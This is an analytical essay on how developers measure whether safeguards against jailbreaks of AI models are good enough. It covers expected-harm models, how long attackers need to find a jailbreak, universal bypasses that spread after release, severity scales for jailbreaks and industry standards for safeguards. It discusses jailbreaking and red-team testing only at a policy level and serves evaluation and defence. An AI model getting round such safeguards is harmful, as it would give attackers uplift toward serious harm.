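To turn these chances into expected harm, suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. The assistant would then add $580 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $160 million with them. If the company's ceiling were $200 million a year, it could release only the version with safeguards.

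The AI Security Institute's 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak, from 10 minutes to seven hours, has little effect in this model. If an attacker who works 40 hours a week spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and can then use it freely, the delay is less than a fifth of a week. Assuming that the chance of success starts at zero and rises linearly between the points in the table, the average falls from 3.6% to about 3.54%, which removes about 2% of the uplift. A 10-minute delay would remove almost none, so both safeguards fail by this measure.

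A seven-hour search would matter much more if attackers had to repeat it. Eight weeks of work is 320 hours, or about 46 such searches. The daily filter retraining in Clymer and colleagues' example could force an attacker to keep searching, so a safeguard that takes only a day to defeat could still pass the test.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

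#### Time as the only cost

The model assumes that the assistant changes only how long an attempt takes, not the number of attempts, the damage each success does or the time people are willing to invest. But a helpful assistant might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't. If the safeguarded assistant doubled the attempts in the example from 20 to 40 a year, its contribution to expected harm would rise from $160 million to $460 million, far above the ceiling. A developer can allow for this by using a higher *a* for the world with the assistant, but would need some idea of how much higher.

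Measuring a safeguard only by the time it takes from misusers can also understate its effect. If someone stops after a warning because they fear the police, they have lost no time, so the warning has no effect in the model unless experts convert the fear into hours.

The formula also produces an odd result when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took 40 weeks, nobody in the example would have any time left, and the average chance of success with AI would be zero, lower than the 0.7% without it. The assistant would appear to reduce risk by using up attackers' time. This follows from the assumption that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. A sensible attacker would give up on the assistant and work without it, so a cautious developer should use the higher of the two success chances, *p*₀ and *p*₂, although this doesn't change the result in the main example.

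#### Expert guesses

The result depends heavily on the share of attackers who would persist for 40 weeks, which nobody can measure directly. If that share were 20% instead of 10%, with 50% in the four-week group, the remaining uplift would double to 1.6 points, or $320 million a year, and the company would fail its own test. A survey of experts can hardly establish whether the share is 10% or 20%, because almost nobody has studied these attackers.

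The uplift trials described earlier can inform estimates of the chances of success, but they also give reason to distrust expert predictions. In the laboratory trial, experts and forecasters overestimated the success rate of novices with AI about fivefold. That error would have made a developer too cautious, but other errors could make a developer not cautious enough.

Expert judgement is also at least part of the evidence for much of the rest of the safety case, including the claims that the requests are representative, that the ban estimate is conservative and that novices following one route are the only serious concern. Clymer and colleagues accept that their toy model has highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that compounding cautious guesses could make an evaluation "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

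Their defence is convincing for some uses of the model. The conclusion that a one-off delay of seven hours barely matters holds for almost any group of attackers willing to work for weeks, but the conclusion that safeguards remove 72% of the uplift depends heavily on the guesses. The model is therefore more useful for identifying inadequate safeguards than for proving that safeguards are adequate. Developers can also use it to find which guesses most need better evidence.

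#### Harms that need few requests

Clymer and colleagues designed the model for projects that involve weeks of work and many requests. They say the safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm. A fake sexual image takes only one successful request, so even a long delay per request adds little time overall. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that move too fast for the company to respond.

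Cyberattacks are also difficult to test because there are too many kinds for any set of requests to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with harder ones. But filters may treat different kinds of attack differently, so a developer would need evidence that the easy tasks are the least protected.

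#### A bypass that spreads after release

The red team's hours become irrelevant if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In the example, the average chance of success would eventually return to 3.6%. Clymer and colleagues would therefore require the developer to keep the red team working after release and to correct the deployment within one month of finding that risk is on course to exceed the ceiling. This might mean improving the filter or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

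Clymer and colleagues tested the rule by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all safeguards useless. With the example settings they invented, risk took three months to cross the ceiling because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A one-month response would therefore leave about two months to notice the problem, though they call the one-month limit arbitrary. They recommend responding as fast as possible and practising beforehand.

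The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. A bypass posted on a popular forum would probably attract some people the safeguards had deterred, and risk would then rise faster than simulated. In the worked example, people who spend four weeks on an attempt could finish before a one-month deadline, and restricting access afterwards would not take back the answers they already had.

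The rule also depends on companies acting on reported problems. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute how severe reported jailbreaks are, set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. A safety case that relies on a one-month response would be more credible if the company published the date of each report and each fix.

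#### Other ways to lower the risk

Safeguards are only one way to keep *U* below the ceiling. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer can also argue that its model is too weak to add much risk, or help society withstand misuse, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the risk model, such measures lower the damage from each success or the chance of success. Halving *D* in the worked example would cut the remaining expected harm from $160 million to $80 million a year with no change to the chatbot. A company that claimed credit for this would need to show that the protection was already in place when it released the chatbot.

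### GovAI's proposed standard

A safety case describes one product, and another company's may rest on different guesses. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, aims to make companies' results comparable. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with the false positive rate on harmless prompts.
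2. Use a standard way to report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards for each major version of the product, since companies may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers or on different platforms.
4. Specify how safeguards must become stronger as the model gives more biological uplift, even within one capability tier.
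5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Create trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those programmes relax the restrictions on the model.

The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness in tier-based systems. A company might require the same safeguards for every model between two thresholds, even though the strongest gives far more help than the weakest. If the unsafeguarded model in the worked example became twice as helpful and the safeguards still caused an eight-week delay, the average chance of success with safeguards would rise from 1.5% to 3.0%. The remaining uplift would almost triple, from 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, while the model stayed in the same tier.

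These recommendations reward openness and make it harder for a company to publish only its best figure. They don't set a pass mark, so a company could follow them all and still have weak safeguards. GovAI's report also acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and leave out some others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine all these safeguards into "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a product is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker.

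The rule for combining results across a product's layers and versions would matter a lot. An attacker has to get through every layer of a version, so a strong layer can make up for a weak one. But the attacker can choose which version to attack, so strong protection on one doesn't make up for weak protection on another. Averaging the results would be wrong for both layers and versions.

Some shared benchmarks already exist. Gray Swan has published results for 54 models on its chemical and biological tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new one for common jailbreak techniques. The index gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, but it doesn't measure how much time a determined attacker would need.

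### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, has proposed rating jailbreaks instead of safeguards. The November 2026 proposal grades each jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

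Anthropic had already proposed a similar scale on 30 June 2026, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. The detailed draft from Anthropic covers only cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
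- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives no new capability gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the company has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

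This kind of scale rewards companies for dealing first with the jailbreaks that matter most. It also gives researchers and companies common terms to use in the disputes over severity that Gleave describes.

Adding the scores can hide important differences, though. Suppose each question is scored from 0 to 4. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 would be powerful and broad, but very hard to use and unknown to attackers. Another that scored 2 on every question would have the same total. If somebody published the first one with simple instructions, it would become far more dangerous than the second, and the company would have to rate it again.

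The scale also leaves out how many people might use a jailbreak and how long they would persist, which are *a* and *f*(*t*) in Clymer and colleagues' model. It doesn't measure how many other jailbreaks remain undiscovered either, so a company could fix every severe jailbreak within days and an expert could still break its safeguards again the following week.

When capability is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when nothing else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The low score makes sense when defenders can find the flaw just as easily. But if the existing tools include other companies'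 poorly protected models, each company could give its own jailbreaks a low score because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The total help available to attackers could then keep growing, even if each company were right about its own contribution.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of finding a jailbreak. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, and at least one developer already has a defence against each one. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and methods for combining them systematically.

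According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, if a model fails the standard, people can break it with techniques that competitors already block, so its developer can't reasonably argue that a defence was technically impossible. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

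A minimum standard makes sense if attackers refused by one model try another, because much of the risk then comes from the capable model with the weakest safeguards they can reach. Improving that model's safeguards may reduce risk more than improving those of the best-protected model.

The standard can't require more than the best existing defences provide, so a model can fail against an attack that defeats every developer's defences and still meet the minimum. Companies may also concentrate on defending against the listed techniques, although FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to raise the standard over time. FAR.AI's announcement describes a minimum based only on attacks withstood, so a government using the standard for procurement should also limit refusals of harmless requests.

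### How companies define success

Company safety frameworks usually start from what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a company sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them. This gives the company a reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't by itself define when they are good enough.

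*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frontier AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 51%.

They looked for two linked measures, a *key risk indicator* that shows how dangerous a model has become and a *key control indicator* that shows how well the mitigations work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching one, and the company should stop development or deployment if it can't meet that level. For instance, a company might promise that once a model passes a certain virology test, no novice will be able to find a universal jailbreak in less than 300 hours. To justify the 300-hour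 figure, the company would need something like Clymer and colleagues' model.

Most frameworks contain much looser language. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. For important decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry. A similar objection applies to Anthropic's jailbreak scale and FAR.AI's standard, because both use what others are doing as their reference point.

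Loose wording has a practical advantage, because nobody knew in advance which tests a new model would make obsolete, and a company locked into a bad numerical target might put its effort into the wrong safeguard. But almost any reasonable effort can satisfy loose wording, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has met its commitment. Stelling and colleagues also assessed only what companies had written down, which may not match how carefully those companies test their safeguards or whether they keep their promises.

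The Future of Life Institute raises similar concerns in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It praises Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework but urges the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and to reverse changes that weakened its commitments to pause. OpenAI's wording may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

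A benchmark score is easy to verify, but it can be the wrong thing to promise if it doesn't reflect what determined attackers can do. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Yet xAI's Grok 4.5 was later the cheapest of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard to break.

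Companies can also define success more precisely for a single safeguard than they do in their general frameworks. For the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists four categories of use. The filters should block everything in the two most dangerous categories, including some work that security professionals do every day. They should allow many low-risk requests, though Anthropic accepts that they will block a large fraction as a "safety margin". Any block in the harmless category is probably an error. Testers can check the filters against these statements, but they can't tell whether the filters have passed because Anthropic doesn't say how many errors of each kind it would tolerate.

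The wording now has legal consequences too. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A ceiling on expected harm would be easier to enforce only if the company had to publish its inputs and explain any changes to them. Otherwise, the company could meet the ceiling by assuming that fewer attackers would persist.
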